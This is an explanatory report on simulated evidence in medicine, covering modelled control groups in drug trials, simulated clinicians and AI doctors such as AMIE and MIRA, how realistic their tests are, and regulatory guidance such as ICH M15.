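The bias is therefore the model's average error for the current patients. Nobody can calculate it from the trial, because everyone in the trial received the drug. Accurate predictions for past patients don't guarantee that it is small, since the current patients may differ from them.

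Suppose 40% of patients respond to a drug and 40% would have responded without it, so the drug has no effect on the response rate. If the modelled control group is based on records of older, poorer care and has a predicted response rate of 32%, the trial will, on average, show a benefit of 8 percentage points.

| Treated patients | Average estimate | 95% margin of error | Chance of falsely finding a benefit |
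|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points | ±9.6 | 37% |
| 400 | 8 points | ±4.8 | 90% |
| 1,600 | 8 points | ±2.4 | Nearly 100% |

Enlarging the trial narrows the interval around the estimate but does not remove the bias. In a randomised trial of the same drug, the chance of falsely finding a benefit would be about 2.5% at any of these sizes.

Companies are tempted anyway because they could recruit far fewer patients. In *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*, Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026) calculate that a trial without controls could need as few as a quarter of the patients in an equally precise randomised trial. Leaving out the control group halves the number, and treating the model's predictions as free of chance error halves it again. The calculation also assumes that the model's average error is zero. All five researchers work at Unlearn.AI, which sells such models.

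### Where the error comes from

Better care is the most obvious reason a control group modelled on past patients can be inaccurate, because those patients fared worse than control patients would today. In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, some otherwise suitable control data come from trials that predate approval of the drugs pirfenidone and nintedanib, according to *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. A model trained on those trials would predict too fast a decline for patients who now take either drug.

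The patients may also differ. Statisticians can adjust for age or severity if the records include them, but often they don't. Russek, Peltner and Haenisch (2025), in *Supplementing Single‐Arm Trials with External Control Arms*, compared five German sources of health data with registered trials that had no control group. The data covered the important entry criteria and at least one main outcome for only 10 of 379 breast cancer trials, and for 2 of 11 trials in ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement.

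The same outcome can be recorded differently in two datasets. Trials scan cancer patients on a fixed schedule, while hospitals may wait for symptoms and so record the tumour's growth later. The British medicines regulator warns in a draft guideline on external controls that the starting date matters too (MHRA, 2025). Suppose a registry counts survival from diagnosis, but a trial counts it from the first dose, two months later. If 10% of patients die in those two months, their deaths lower the measured survival of the control group but not of the group taking the drug.

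Patients in a trial without controls know they are getting the new drug and may report feeling better for that reason alone. Hospital records don't contain this placebo response. Bertolini and colleagues add that surgery can produce a different placebo response from a pill, so even the placebo groups of past trials may be a misleading comparison. They suggest building an assumed placebo response into the model, but the result would then depend on that assumption.

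Van der Schaar and colleagues propose using a digital twin in place of a participant who withdraws. But Chao-Yi Wu of Massachusetts General Hospital pointed out at the MRCT Center webinar that people who leave tend to be sicker and more burdened than those who stay. A twin trained mainly on people who stayed would probably predict better outcomes for those who leave than they would have.

Bertolini and colleagues recommend a partial remedy called a doubly robust estimator. It gives more weight to past patients who resemble those in the trial, measures the model's average error on them, and corrects the estimate by that amount. If the model predicts that 32% of such patients respond and 35% did, the correction raises the predicted control rate to 35%. With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either the model or the weights are right, provided the records include every important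 difference between past and present patients. It would not have helped in the example of the useless drug, because the model was right about past patients. The correction would be zero and the 8-point error would remain.

### How borrowing methods respond to conflict

In statistics, borrowing means combining a trial's own controls with outside data. The simplest method is to pool the two. Suppose the outside data count as 200 patients with a response rate of 32%, and 20 of the trial's 50 real controls (40%) respond. Pooling gives a control rate of 33.6%. If the true rate is 40%, this removes only a fifth of the error in the outside data.

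More careful methods reduce the weight of the outside data when they conflict with the real controls. One of them starts with two possibilities: either the outside data apply to this trial, or they say nothing about it. The statisticians might give each a probability of 50% in advance. After the trial, the probability that the data apply becomes

$$\frac{0.5\,L_1}{0.5\,L_1 + 0.5\,L_0},$$

where $L_1$ is the chance of seeing the real controls' result if the outside data apply, and $L_0$ is the chance if they don't. With 20 responders, $L_1$ is about 5.8% and $L_0$ about 2.0%, so the probability rises to 75%. (This treats every response rate as equally likely if the outside data don't apply.) The final control rate is an average over both possibilities.

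| Real controls who respond | Probability that the outside data apply | Estimated control rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 50 (32%) | 85% | 32% |
| 20 of 50 (40%) | 75% | 35% |
| 25 of 50 (50%) | 24% | 46% |
| 30 of 50 (60%) | Under 1% | 59% |

A small control group protects mainly against large errors. When the real controls do far better than predicted, the method gives the outside data almost no weight. It corrects the 8-point error less well, because a gap of that size could easily arise by chance among 50 patients. In that case it even increases the weight on the outside data, and the estimate is still about 5 points too low.

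Without real controls, there is no result to put into the formula, so the probability stays at whatever value the statisticians chose, such as 50%. This is why the MHRA prefers a small randomised control group with added outside data to external controls alone. Its guideline doesn't cover simulated controls, but the same reasoning applies to them. *Augmenting external control arms using Bayesian borrowing*, a case study in lung cancer, found that borrowing can make estimates more precise and may help researchers detect bias, if suitable outside data exist.

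### Making more controls from the trial's own

A company could avoid outside data by enrolling some controls and training a model on them to generate the rest. Fernandes, Porcher and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating virtual-control-augmented trials for reproducing treatment effects from original RCTs*, tested this on two completed stroke trials, IST with 19,435 patients and IST-3 with 3,035. They pretended that recruitment of controls had stopped early and replaced the missing controls with virtual patients generated by two kinds of neural network.

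In IST, treatment lowered the risk of death or dependency by 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With virtual controls from one of the networks, the estimate became an increase of 0.4 points when they were based on the first 10% of the real controls, and a reduction of 2.1 points when they were based on the first 50%. The researchers then repeated this with 1,000 random selections of real controls. In the worst setting, 64% of the augmented trials showed a significant effect that the original trial had not shown.

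The generator reproduces any chance error in the patient data it was trained on. If 36 of the first 100 controls respond when the true rate is 40%, it might add 900 virtual controls who also respond at 36%. The standard analysis counts all 1,000 as independent people and gives a margin of error of 3 points. The margin should be about 9 points, because all the information comes from the 100 real patients.

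Fernandes and colleagues note that both trials' results were close to the significance threshold, so small shifts could move them across it. They also did not test generators that use outside information.

### Replacing the controls of completed trials

The best test of a modelled control group is to hide the real one in a finished randomised trial and see whether the substitute gives the same result. Bertolini and colleagues did this for a trial of celecoxib in about 300 people with ALS and a trial of coenzyme Q10 in about 600 people with Huntington's disease. They also compared the real control groups with the modelled ones, which should not differ.

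Bias is given here as a share of the outcome's standard deviation, ignoring its direction. In ALS, the average was about 6% for the doubly robust method and 11% for the others. In Huntington's disease, it was about 14% for the doubly robust method and for the model alone, and 20% to 23% for methods that only matched or weighted past patients. Most of the differences could be due to chance, and some apparent bias would appear even with a perfect method. Still, 14% is not negligible. For blood pressure with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, it would be about 2 mmHg, compared with the drug's 5 mmHg benefit in the earlier examples.

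The researchers then made the test harder by removing many of the past patients who most resembled the trial's participants. Bias grew with every method, but least with the model alone. This supports the claim that a model can use data from less similar patients when close matches are scarce.

External controls have done well in some tests and badly in others. Swaminathan and colleagues, cited in the pulmonary fibrosis review, rebuilt the placebo group of a phase 2 trial from several sources. Patients from earlier trials declined at nearly the same rate as the real placebo group, but patients from a registry and from hospital records did not. The earlier trials had an advantage because the phase 2 trial excluded anyone taking the newer drugs.

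Hospital data gave a closer match in Hodgkin lymphoma. *Constructing an External Control Arm Using the French REALYSA Cohort* compared 410 trial patients with 191 patients given the same treatment in routine care. After weighting, the hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.98, where 1 means no difference. But the 95% interval ran from 0.59 to 1.62, so the comparison could have missed a bias as large as the effect of a good drug.

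The choice of controls can change the estimated effect of a treatment. In a leukaemia trial, two-year survival was 13% with the experimental treatment and 23% in the randomised control group of 70 patients. *Feasibility of a prospective real-time monitoring system capturing real-world data* replaced those controls with 51 matched patients from routine care, whose two-year survival was 18%. The treatment's apparent disadvantage fell from 10 percentage points to 5, though neither difference was statistically significant.

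The results can also depend on how researchers select and analyse the patients. This happened in an attempt to imitate the control groups of trials behind cancer drug approvals, summarised by Flatiron, a company that supplies data from cancer clinics. Here too, a company could choose the most flattering version unless it had fixed the method in advance.

Wu built two sets of controls, one matched and one simulated, for a trial of regular video conversations with isolated people aged 75 and over. The two sets largely agreed on which participants had benefited (0.92 on one cognitive test and 0.87 on another). This is weaker evidence than agreement with real controls would be, because both sets drew on historical data and could share the same error.

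Generating many synthetic control groups doesn't remove bias in the data used to create them. Clinical Trials Arena reports that a lung fibrosis trial with no control group of its own compared its patients with 20,000 synthetic control groups and found a significant benefit from the drug buloxibutid. All 20,000 came from real-world data, so a bias in those data could affect every one.

### Rare and fatal diseases

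The case for replacement is strongest when the alternative is no comparison at all. *Strategic roadmap for delivery of clinical trials*, a consensus on rare childhood brain tumours, reports that parents of children with incurable cancers are sometimes reluctant to join a randomised trial because they want the new treatment. It cites the SPRINT trial, in which 50 children with inoperable nerve tumours all received the drug selumetinib. Researchers compared them with 92 patients from a separate study and found that the tumours of the children in SPRINT went much longer without growing.

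A modelled control group can be enough to show a large effect, even if the model is inaccurate. Suppose a model predicts that 10% of patients with a fatal disease will live for a year without a new drug, and 30 of 50 patients who take it (60%) do. The lower end of the margin of error is about 46%, so the model's prediction would have to be 36 points too low to account for the benefit. An error that large is unlikely if several independent sources show that nearly all patients die within a year without the drug. The same model could not be used to judge a drug that raises survival from 10% to 15%, because an error of five points would account for the whole difference.

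Some families who would refuse a 50% chance of standard care might accept a smaller one. If a trial of 60 patients assigns four to the drug for every one to standard care, it has 12 real controls. Borrowed data can then supply most of the information about the control group, but comparing those data with 12 real controls would reveal only large errors.

Wu extends the ethical argument to Alzheimer's disease, where she considers placebos harder to justify now that doctors can prescribe lecanemab and donanemab. The argument is weaker there because researchers can randomise patients between a new drug and an approved one. The approvals also make the old placebo data less useful for modelling, because those data come from patients who took neither drug.

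## Whether simulated clinicians behave like real ones

Modelled controls replace patients, and developers of medical AI also use software in place of doctors, for two different purposes. A simulated clinician stands in for the doctors who would use a product, so it should make the same mistakes they do. An AI doctor is the product, so it should make fewer mistakes than human doctors and doesn't need to behave like them. But if its developers test it on simulated patients, those patients need to behave like real ones.

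### 125 doctors and 7,500 sepsis diagnoses

VICTRE's computer readers were very simple simulated clinicians that scored images without advice. *Establishing Rigorous and Cost-effective Clinical Trials for Artificial Intelligence Models* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes VC-MedAI, a simulator built for the harder task of imitating doctors who diagnose sepsis with the help of an AI tool. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients who get antibiotics early are more likely to survive.

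The researchers first needed data on how real doctors respond to such tools. They recruited 125 doctors from 14 medical centres in China and gave them stored records from MIMIC, a public database of American hospital patients. For each record, the doctor made a preliminary diagnosis from basic measurements and the patient's history, then looked at further test results and made a final one. Each doctor diagnosed six randomly allocated patients in each of ten settings, which gives 125 × 6 × 10 = 7,500 diagnoses:

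- one setting without any AI tool;
- one with a sham tool that gave random advice, which the doctors did not know;
- six with tools of low, medium and high accuracy, each tested once with doctors who knew its quality and once with doctors who did not;
- two with a new, highly accurate tool built by a different method, again with and without that knowledge.

VC-MedAI learned from the first eight settings, and the researchers kept the two with the new tool for testing it.

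To create a simulated clinician, the program draws a job grade, from trainee to chief physician, and then draws the age, department, experience and other traits from real doctors of that grade. This avoids combinations such as a 26-year-old chief physician. A machine-learning model made of many small decision trees then predicts the doctor's diagnosis from eight facts about the doctor, nine about the AI tool (including its advice) and the patient's record. The researchers compressed the record from 2,474 numbers to 17 so that it would not outweigh the 17 facts about the doctor and the tool. Separate models predict how long the doctor takes and which test results the doctor opens.

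### How well VC-MedAI predicted the doctors

In the test with the new tool, VC-MedAI's AUC was 0.81 for preliminary diagnoses and 0.82 for final ones. So if a doctor diagnosed sepsis in one case and not in another, the simulator scored the first case higher about four times out of five. The AUC measures how well the simulator predicts doctors' decisions, whether or not they were right, rather than how well it detects sepsis. The average accuracy of the simulated and real doctors differed by about 3%.

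The match was less close in smaller groups. Across 35 categories, such as age bands and hospital departments, the average deviation was 6.5% for preliminary diagnoses and 7.4% for final ones. Deviations for preliminary diagnoses were largest for doctors in orthopaedics (33%), at medical universities (25%) and in paediatrics (16%). Gao and colleagues attribute these partly to small samples. The virtual population, whose make-up is modelled on the real one, has only one orthopaedic doctor and two doctors at medical universities. Chance could therefore explain much of the deviation, but these samples are too small to show whether the simulator works for these groups.

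The test was also easier than it sounds. The simulator had been trained on earlier decisions by the same 125 doctors, half the diagnoses were of a group of patients from the training data, and the new tool was about as accurate as one of the old ones. A test with new doctors would be more convincing.

Gao and colleagues also built a version of the simulator that receives no information about the patient, and its AUCs were almost the same, 0.79 and 0.82. They conclude that this version should work for other diseases too, though they tested it only on sepsis. But both versions may predict diagnoses largely from the AI tool's advice, which already reflects the patient's condition. It would be useful to compare them with a simple rule that assumes doctors always accept that advice.

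### An error as large as some of the effects

Whether a 3% deviation is small depends on the size of the effects a trial needs to measure. Gao and colleagues report doctors' accuracy as an AUC, which for yes-or-no diagnoses is the average of the share of sepsis patients whom doctors correctly diagnose and the share of other patients whom they correctly clear. With the medium-quality tool, these shares were 77% and 61%, which average 69%. Without a tool, the doctors' AUC was 64.45%.

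| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Smallest improvement with an AI tool | 1.95 |
| Improvement with random advice | 3.37 |
| Largest improvement with an AI tool | 10.9 |
| Deviation between simulated and real doctors | About 3 |

If the simulator is accurate for doctors without a tool but off by 3 points for doctors with one, a tool that really adds 1.95 points could appear to add about 5 or take away about 1. A tool that adds 10.9 points would still look clearly helpful. An error of this size could also hide differences between tools, such as the 3-point gap between doctors who knew they had a medium-quality tool, who scored 69%, and those who knew they had a high-quality one, who scored 66%.

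Errors that are the same with and without a tool would cancel out when estimating the tool's effect, and one result suggests that this may happen. The real doctors recognised sepsis about four and a half minutes later with the new tool than without it, and the simulated doctors showed almost exactly the same delay. This is the most encouraging evidence for VC-MedAI because it concerns the tool's effect and not just an average. But this is only one effect, and it was so close to zero that a simulator predicting no change would have been nearly as accurate.

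Gao and colleagues suggest that random advice helped because doctors become more cautious when a tool disagrees with them, even if the tool is wrong. They argue that trials of medical AI need a sham tool as a control, much as drug trials need a placebo. A tool that adds 1.95 points would fall short of that control, because random advice added more.

A sham control is a good idea because, without one, the benefit of a second look would be mistaken for a benefit of the tool. But the 3.37-point gain from random advice may be due to chance. Each setting had 750 diagnoses, so if half the patients had sepsis, the margin of error for a difference between two settings would be larger than that, at roughly 5 points. VC-MedAI was trained on these diagnoses, so its simulated doctors may benefit from random advice even if real ones don't.

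VC-MedAI's main advantage is speed. It produced 7,500 simulated diagnoses in under five hours, so a developer could use it to discard a poor design before recruiting any doctors. At its current accuracy, it is better suited to detecting large effects than to choosing between similar tools.

### Rules written by hand

No other group appears to have published a replication of VC-MedAI. The closest later work, *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025), simulates psychologists who review an AI tool's ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress. It expands 276 recorded interviews into 480,000 simulated decisions. Its main finding is that adding a confirmation step makes the simulated psychologists accept the AI's rating 23% more often.

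No real psychologists took part, and the simulated ones follow rules that the researchers wrote. The base weight for accepting the AI's rating is 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on how severe the predicted risk is. Another rule changes a decision to overrule the AI into an acceptance if the probability of overruling is below a threshold. The threshold represents the extra effort of overruling, and raising it can only increase acceptance. The 23% therefore follows from the rules and is not evidence about real psychologists. Cenacchi and colleagues present the system as a way to test software before recruiting clinicians, and it can do that even if the simulated psychologists are unrealistic.

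Real doctors may also respond to advice in ways that a simple simulator leaves out. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for written sepsis cases. It compares their choices with those of a simulated clinician who always agrees with the AI, and counts how often the real clinicians chose the treatment the AI mentioned, a similar one or something else. For instance, advice might persuade a doctor to give more fluid, but less than the AI suggested. VC-MedAI can't represent this partial influence because its diagnoses are only yes or no.

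### A virtual hospital for AI doctors

Developers often test AI doctors on written cases that give all the facts at the start and in which slow or wasteful answers have no consequences. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation*, propose a virtual hospital in which every decision changes what happens next. Its "patient engine" simulates how each patient's disease progresses and responds to treatment, while its "hospital engine" tracks beds, equipment and staff workloads. If the AI doctor orders an unnecessary scan for one patient, another may have to wait for the scanner and get worse.

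According to mHealthSpot's *Medical AI gets its own flight simulator for training*, the simulator's patient engine uses real medical records and disease templates written by specialists. HLTH (2026) adds that the score combines patients' outcomes with the hospital's efficiency, and that the simulator can test an AI doctor during a network failure or several simultaneous emergencies.

Luo and colleagues write that the simulator "would use" the two engines, whereas mHealthSpot reports that researchers in Seoul and at Harvard have built it. At least part of it works, since *Asclepius* (2026) tests AI agents in a version that simulates several hours in an emergency department. Patients arrive at different times, test results come back after a delay, and each patient has a hidden threshold for getting worse. A language model then grades the agent from 1 to 5 on its diagnoses, critical actions,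 timing and decisions about where patients should go next. This is a harder test than a written case, but it covers only an emergency department, and the proposal is for a whole hospital.

The results depend on how realistic those thresholds are. Suppose a simulated patient gets worse after 60 minutes without antibiotics. An AI doctor that gives them at 50 minutes passes the test, and one that gives them at 70 minutes fails. If similar real patients can safely wait 90 minutes, both doctors acted in time. To set the threshold correctly, the modellers need data on patients who were treated late, but those patients may differ in other ways from patients treated early.

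### AMIE and MIRA

In June 2026, *Nature* published studies of two AI doctors that matched or outperformed human doctors in simulations. Google's AMIE manages outpatients over several visits. MIRA, developed mainly by academic researchers in Germany, handles emergency cases in a simulated hospital records system.

The preprint *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) compared AMIE with primary care doctors. In text chats, trained actors played each patient twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. Over three visits, the actors revealed new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment, and specialist doctors rated the resulting plans.

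One language model played the patient, using the history in a real MIMIC record, and another, MIRA, played the doctor. No human patients or actors took part. MIRA could question the patient, order tests, prescribe drugs, request operations and admit the patient to hospital, choosing from more than 85,000 options.

The figures in the table come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, and *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* by Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes widely about medical AI.

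| | AMIE | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 scenarios with three visits each | 574 emergency cases with eight diagnoses, 311 of them also given to doctors |
| Patients | Actors | A language model |
| Human doctors | 21 | 10, including a board-certified group of 4 |
| Main result | Appropriate plan at first visit: AI 95%, doctors 72% | Correct diagnosis: AI 87.8%, board-certified doctors 78.1% |
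| Treatment | Precise treatment plan: AI 95%, doctors 67% | Relevant procedures ordered: AI 53.5%, board-certified doctors 38.3% |

MIRA ordered more of the available blood tests than the board-certified doctors (51% against 28%) but fewer scans. A doctor reviewed 468 prescriptions and judged 99.8% of them correct. Both systems used language models that Topol calls "already obsolete", so newer models would probably do better on the same tests.

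The comparisons put the human doctors at a disadvantage. They were not used to treating patients by text chat, whereas AMIE's developers had trained its conversational part on simulated dialogues, according to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026). Topol notes that one doctor in the AMIE study wrote only that the patient should get an antibiotic, while AMIE specified the drug, dose and duration. Some of AMIE's lead in precision may therefore come from writing down more detail rather than from treating patients better.

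MIRA's scoring initially had a similar flaw, as the published peer reviews of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) show. In the first version of the study, MIRA correctly listed 94.6% of the medicines that patients already took, and the doctors listed 5.1%. Most of this gap arose because doctors often write "continue home meds", which the scoring didn't credit. After the researchers changed the scoring and recruited the board-certified doctors, that group departed from the hospital record in only 11.5% of decisions.

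Outside experts mostly praised the studies but doubted that the results would carry over to real hospitals. In pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making*, the Oxford sociologist Catherine Pope says the tests are far from the "messy, complex, human world of everyday healthcare". Topol objects that both systems handle only text and that the cases were unusually clean. He co-wrote *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* with Jakob Kather, who led the MIRA study, and Vivek Natarajan, who works on AMIE, so he is not entirely an outsider. Parakkal Unni, of the University of Sheffield, warns that MIRA's language model may have been trained on publications based on the MIMIC records.

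### The patient as a perfect historian

One of the *Nature* referees called MIRA's simulated patient a "perfect historian". The patient's story came from a discharge summary, which a doctor writes after the diagnosis is known. By then the doctor has sorted the relevant symptoms from the irrelevant ones, which is part of what MIRA was supposed to do.

The MIRA team responded with further tests, in which the simulated patient answered rephrased versions of doctors' questions consistently in 99.4% of 622 comparisons. About 99% of its answers agreed with the record. It never revealed the diagnosis too early in 933 conversations, or in response to 880 attempts to trick it. These results show that the simulated patient repeats the record reliably, but not that it behaves like a real patient, who might forget a symptom, get a date wrong or mention chest pain only as the appointment ends.

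A referee also suggested asking the doctors how realistic the simulation felt. The team replied that the doctors would no longer remember accurately, and that their ability to complete the cases was a sign of realism. The second argument is weak, since doctors can also complete a multiple-choice exam, which doesn't resemble treating patients.

The cases were tidier than real ones in other ways. The team left out patients with unclear diagnoses. Tests that the original doctors had not ordered came back as "N/A", which the team defends as safer than inventing a result. The simulation therefore cannot show whether an extra test would have helped, and a missing result may hint at what the original doctors thought.

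Other simulations suggest that an AI tool's accuracy can depend heavily on how patients talk. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated patients with depression, built from health records, who varied in how well they could discuss their health. One patient might mention "my morning pill for my nerves", and another might give the drug's name and dose. An AI tool for choosing antidepressants identified the right medical concept at its first attempt 81.9% of the time for the most health-literate patients but only 47.6% for the least. The exact gap depends on how the researchers imagined such patients speaking, so it needs checking with real ones, but it suggests that testing only with articulate patients could make an AI doctor look much better than it is.

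MIRA's performance did not suffer when its simulated patients were anxious, paranoid or in denial about their illness, but Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentClinic*, found large drops in accuracy when they gave simulated doctors and patients various biases. They also found that an AI doctor's score varied substantially with the language model that played the patient. A developer could therefore improve a product's results by changing only the patient model.

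Simulated patients can also be built from the scripts written for standardised patients, the actors medical schools have long used to examine students. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*, turned 1,638 standardised patient cases into simulations, each with a checklist. Twelve clinicians reviewed 100 simulated consultations, and 97.7% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated things such as whether the simulation followed the script and whether the conversation made clinical sense, so the high ratings don't show that the simulations resemble real patients.

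The best model in that study, GPT-5.5, completed only 60.4% of the checklist items, although AMIE, which used a much older model, had outscored doctors. The two results don't necessarily conflict. The checklists come from teaching cases and also cover skills such as breaking bad news, and it is hard to judge AI doctors by a 60% score until human doctors have tried the same cases.

### From actors to real patients

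The study that comes closest to comparing simulated and real consultations took place at a Boston clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE interview 100 patients by text chat up to five days before their urgent care appointments. A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it. Eight weeks later, three other doctors used the patients' records to decide each patient's final diagnosis. The analysis covers the 98 patients who kept their appointments.

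Tu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of an earlier version of AMIE, using actors and 159 scripted scenarios. Their results appear in the *Nature Medicine* comment.

| | Actors (Tu and colleagues) | Real patients (Brodeur and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE's first diagnosis correct | 78% | 56% |
| Correct diagnosis in AMIE's top three | 90% | 75% |
| Comparison with doctors | AMIE more accurate | No significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses |

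AMIE did worse with real patients than in scripted cases, even though it ran on a newer language model. The gap doesn't reliably measure how much simulation overstates an AI doctor's performance, because the illnesses also differed. A scripted case has one right answer, while real complaints often clear up before anyone confirms the cause. In 52 of the 98 real cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis.

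AMIE's lead over the doctors also disappeared. Doctors who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated them about as appropriate and safe as those of the clinic's doctors, but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinic's doctors had an advantage because they met the patients and could read AMIE's interview and list of diagnoses beforehand, whereas the comparison with actors had put doctors at a disadvantage by confining them to text chat. Neither study shows whether AMIE or the doctors would do better if both could work in their usual way.

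AI doctors sometimes still outperform human doctors on real cases. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, another study cited in the *Nature Medicine* comment, gave OpenAI's o1 model the written records of 76 real emergency patients. The model reached an exact or near-exact diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for doctors. However, hospital staff had already questioned the patients and written down the answers.

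The Boston study was also reassuring about safety, within limits. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, though they once corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be about 3%. The clinic excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and participants needed to have English as their main language and a device other than a phone. Two more patients had to leave the study partway through because they wanted to discuss something other than their stated reason for visiting, which an actor following a script would not do.

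### Tired doctors and patients' later health

Most plans for AI doctors keep a human in charge. Kather compares AI agents to an aeroplane's autopilot, according to EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research centre where he works. Testing such a system requires both a realistic patient and a realistic supervisor, but none of these studies simulated the two together. MIRA's diagnosis was wrong in about 12% of the cases it shared with doctors. A supervising doctor who caught half of those errors would leave about 6% of patients with a wrong diagnosis, while a tired doctor who caught only a fifth would leave nearly 10%.

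VC-MedAI has no measure of fatigue or workload. Its doctors read stored records and spent about two minutes on a preliminary diagnosis, with no other patients waiting. The virtual hospital tracks staff workloads, but mainly to limit how much work staff can do. To show how overwork affects their judgement, it would need data on the mistakes doctors make at the end of a long shift.

Doctors' trust in a tool is also hard to simulate because it changes with experience. VC-MedAI accounts for whether a doctor is on the first or the sixth patient with a given tool, but six patients are too few to show what happens over months. Doctors might follow 80% of a tool's warnings in the first week and 40% after half a year of false alarms. A simulator trained on data from the first week would then predict that doctors follow twice as many warnings as they eventually do.

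The biggest gap in these studies is that they don't measure patients' later health. Gao and colleagues measured how much earlier doctors recognised sepsis, and argue that earlier recognition leads to earlier antibiotics and better survival. Each step is plausible, but earlier recognition is only a surrogate for survival, and a tool that speeds it up may also lead doctors to give antibiotics to patients who don't need them. The patients in MIMIC had been treated years before, so the doctors' decisions couldn't affect them. The actors who played AMIE's patients had no illness to recover from, and in the Boston study the researchers used the eight weeks of records to establish diagnoses, not to see whether AMIE had improved anyone's health. Topol wants a randomised trial comparing patients treated by AI alone, by doctors alone and by both together, but doesn't expect one soon because it would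 be hard to fund and the models are still improving quickly.

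## What evidence regulators ask for

Regulators usually judge a company's simulation on whether it can answer one particular question. Nexithon Technologies gives the example of whether a heart valve of a certain size will fit a 72-year-old woman with calcium deposits around her own valve. A regulator may need new evidence before relying on the same simulator for another valve or group of patients.

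### What the law requires

American law requires a company to use "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, to show that a new drug works. FDA regulations define a clinical investigation as an experiment in which people receive the drug, so a fully simulated trial doesn't count as one. The rules on control groups are looser and allow comparisons with past patients in some circumstances, such as when a disease has a high and predictable death rate.

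Device law leaves more room for simulation. Many devices need no clinical trial if the company can show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

On 21 September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its drug regulations and recognises computer models as one kind. The change concerns tests that companies run outside the human body, though supporters of simulation can fairly call it progress. According to Nexithon Technologies, the rule doesn't change the standard of evidence and doesn't apply to devices.

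Most of what regulators have written about simulation is guidance, which does not bind companies. FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) explains that "should" in guidance means "suggested or recommended, but not required". A company may use another approach that satisfies the law, but in practice it must persuade reviewers that the alternative is as good, so most companies have a strong reason to follow the guidance.

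### The steps of ICH M15

M15 is the main guideline on models in drug development. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common guidelines, adopted it on 29 January 2026. The FDA issued its version in June, and the European Medicines Agency's version, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), took effect on 23 July. M15 covers almost every kind of drug model, from simple equations for how the body clears a drug to systems pharmacology and machine learning.

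The company fills in a table with the following entries:

1. **Question of interest:** what the company wants to find out, such as which dose to test next.
2. **Context of use:** the role and scope of the model in answering that question, the data used to build it, and any other evidence that bears on the answer.
3. **Model influence:** the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence.
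4. **Consequence of a wrong decision:** how bad the harm could be and how likely a wrong decision is to cause it.
5. **Model risk:** the combination of model influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.
6. **Model impact:** how far the approach departs from what regulators normally expect.

The company rates the last four as low, medium or high and justifies each rating. If the model's output is the only support for a decision, the company should generally rate the model's influence as high. Strong evidence from other sources can lower this rating to medium or low.

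Model risk is low if influence and consequence are both low, and high if both are high. When the two ratings differ, the company has to argue which one matters more. The risk depends on how the model is used, so the same simulator can be low-risk for one question and high-risk for another.

The company also proposes technical criteria, the standards the model has to meet for this question, and ideally agrees on them with the regulator before evaluating the model. Besides verification and validation, M15 calls for an applicability assessment, which checks whether the model and data suit the intended use. For example, a model that predicts adults' blood pressure well may not be applicable to children.

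Models with higher risk need a more thorough evaluation. M15 generally encourages companies to test their models on independent data, and says this can be essential for some uses. Companies should also examine how much the result depends on their assumptions, and give regulators access to the data and code.

M15 recommends writing down the planned analysis before seeing the data or running the model, and explaining any later changes. This partly answers the sceptics' worry that a company could try twenty sets of assumptions and submit the best result. But a regulator may be unable to tell whether the company ran the simulation privately before it wrote the plan.

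### One model, two decisions

Suppose a company has tested a blood pressure drug at 10 mg and 40 mg in phase 2, and the higher dose made many patients dizzy. A model fitted to the results predicts that 20 mg would lower blood pressure by 5 mmHg and cause much less dizziness. The company could use this prediction to choose the dose for phase 3, or it could try to skip phase 3 and apply for approval with a simulated trial. It might fill in the table like this:

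| | Choosing the phase 3 dose | Replacing phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which dose should the trial test? | Is 20 mg safe and effective enough to approve? |
| Other evidence | Phase 2 results at 10 and 40 mg | Phase 2 results at 10 and 40 mg |
| Model influence | Medium | High |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Medium: phase 3 may fail, but doctors monitor the patients | High: the public may take a useless or harmful drug |
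| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Model impact | Low: companies often choose doses this way | High |

Choosing the wrong dose could have significant consequences, even though phase 3 would test the prediction. If 20 mg is too weak, the trial will show that it doesn't work well enough, but not that 30 mg would have worked, so the company might abandon a useful drug.

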